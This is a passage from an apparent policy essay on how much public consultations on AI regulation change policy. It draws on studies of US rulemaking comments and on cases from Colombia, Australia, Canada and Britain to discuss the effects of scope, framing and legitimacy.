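Over two-thirds of the citations come with no change, and most of the rejected comments are from businesses, as Love found. But businesses succeed a third of the time, compared with a quarter for charities. They also get 20 of the 25 changes, so they can have more influence than anyone else even though they lose most of their arguments.

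Neither figure measures how often comments in general succeed. An agency may cite a comment that supports its proposal and so requires no change, and it may leave many comments uncited.

These studies also concern draft rules, whereas most American consultations on AI have taken place before there was a draft to change. Comments could be more influential at that stage, because officials have not yet committed themselves, or less influential, because nobody has to answer them. Tran and colleagues could not test for influence, since many of the dockets they studied had not yet led to any regulation.

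### What is left for framing to do

US agencies make a fair number of changes to draft rules after consulting the public, but the early consultations on AI seem to have had less effect. Colombia's roadmap kept its basic structure, the AI Action Plan followed the president's stated aims, and Australia dropped its guardrails after consulting on them twice. If answers rarely change rules, framing cannot affect regulation much by changing what people write. It would have to work mainly by determining which subjects officials consider, or by giving a government a record it can use to defend its actions.

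The September 2025 request shows the effect of scope most clearly. Officials who ask only about barriers will get a list of barriers, and will have to look elsewhere for reasons to keep the rules on it. But scope did not decide everything in the other American cases. Intellectual property was on the official list of topics for the AI Action Plan, yet the 9,000 people who wrote about copyright got nothing. Business groups used a consultation about federal laws to ask for an override of state laws, knowing that the White House had already shown interest in the idea. Whether the government agrees with a proposal matters more than whether the proposal is in scope.

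Legitimacy is harder to measure, but governments clearly value being able to say that they listened. Colombia's ministry wrote that citizens had "improved" its roadmap, and Love describes agencies doing the same thing more formally when they build a legal record. Framing makes such claims easier. A government that asks which rules hinder AI can truthfully report that most respondents named some, and a careless reader may take this as public support for deregulation. Similarly, Canada's summary of responses made its experts look more united than they were.

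Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people, on average across member countries, thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. If most people expect officials to ignore them, a consultation will do little to win their trust. It may still help win over judges, journalists and legislators, who can check whether it took place.

Answers may also matter by prompting small changes to a policy's wording. Shapiro found that agencies often accept requests for clarification, and in AI regulation a few words can determine which models a rule covers, as with "match or exceed" in the British definition of frontier AI. A respondent could ask to change such words without challenging the policy, and might well succeed. But they would need a draft to edit, and none of the three American requests contained one.
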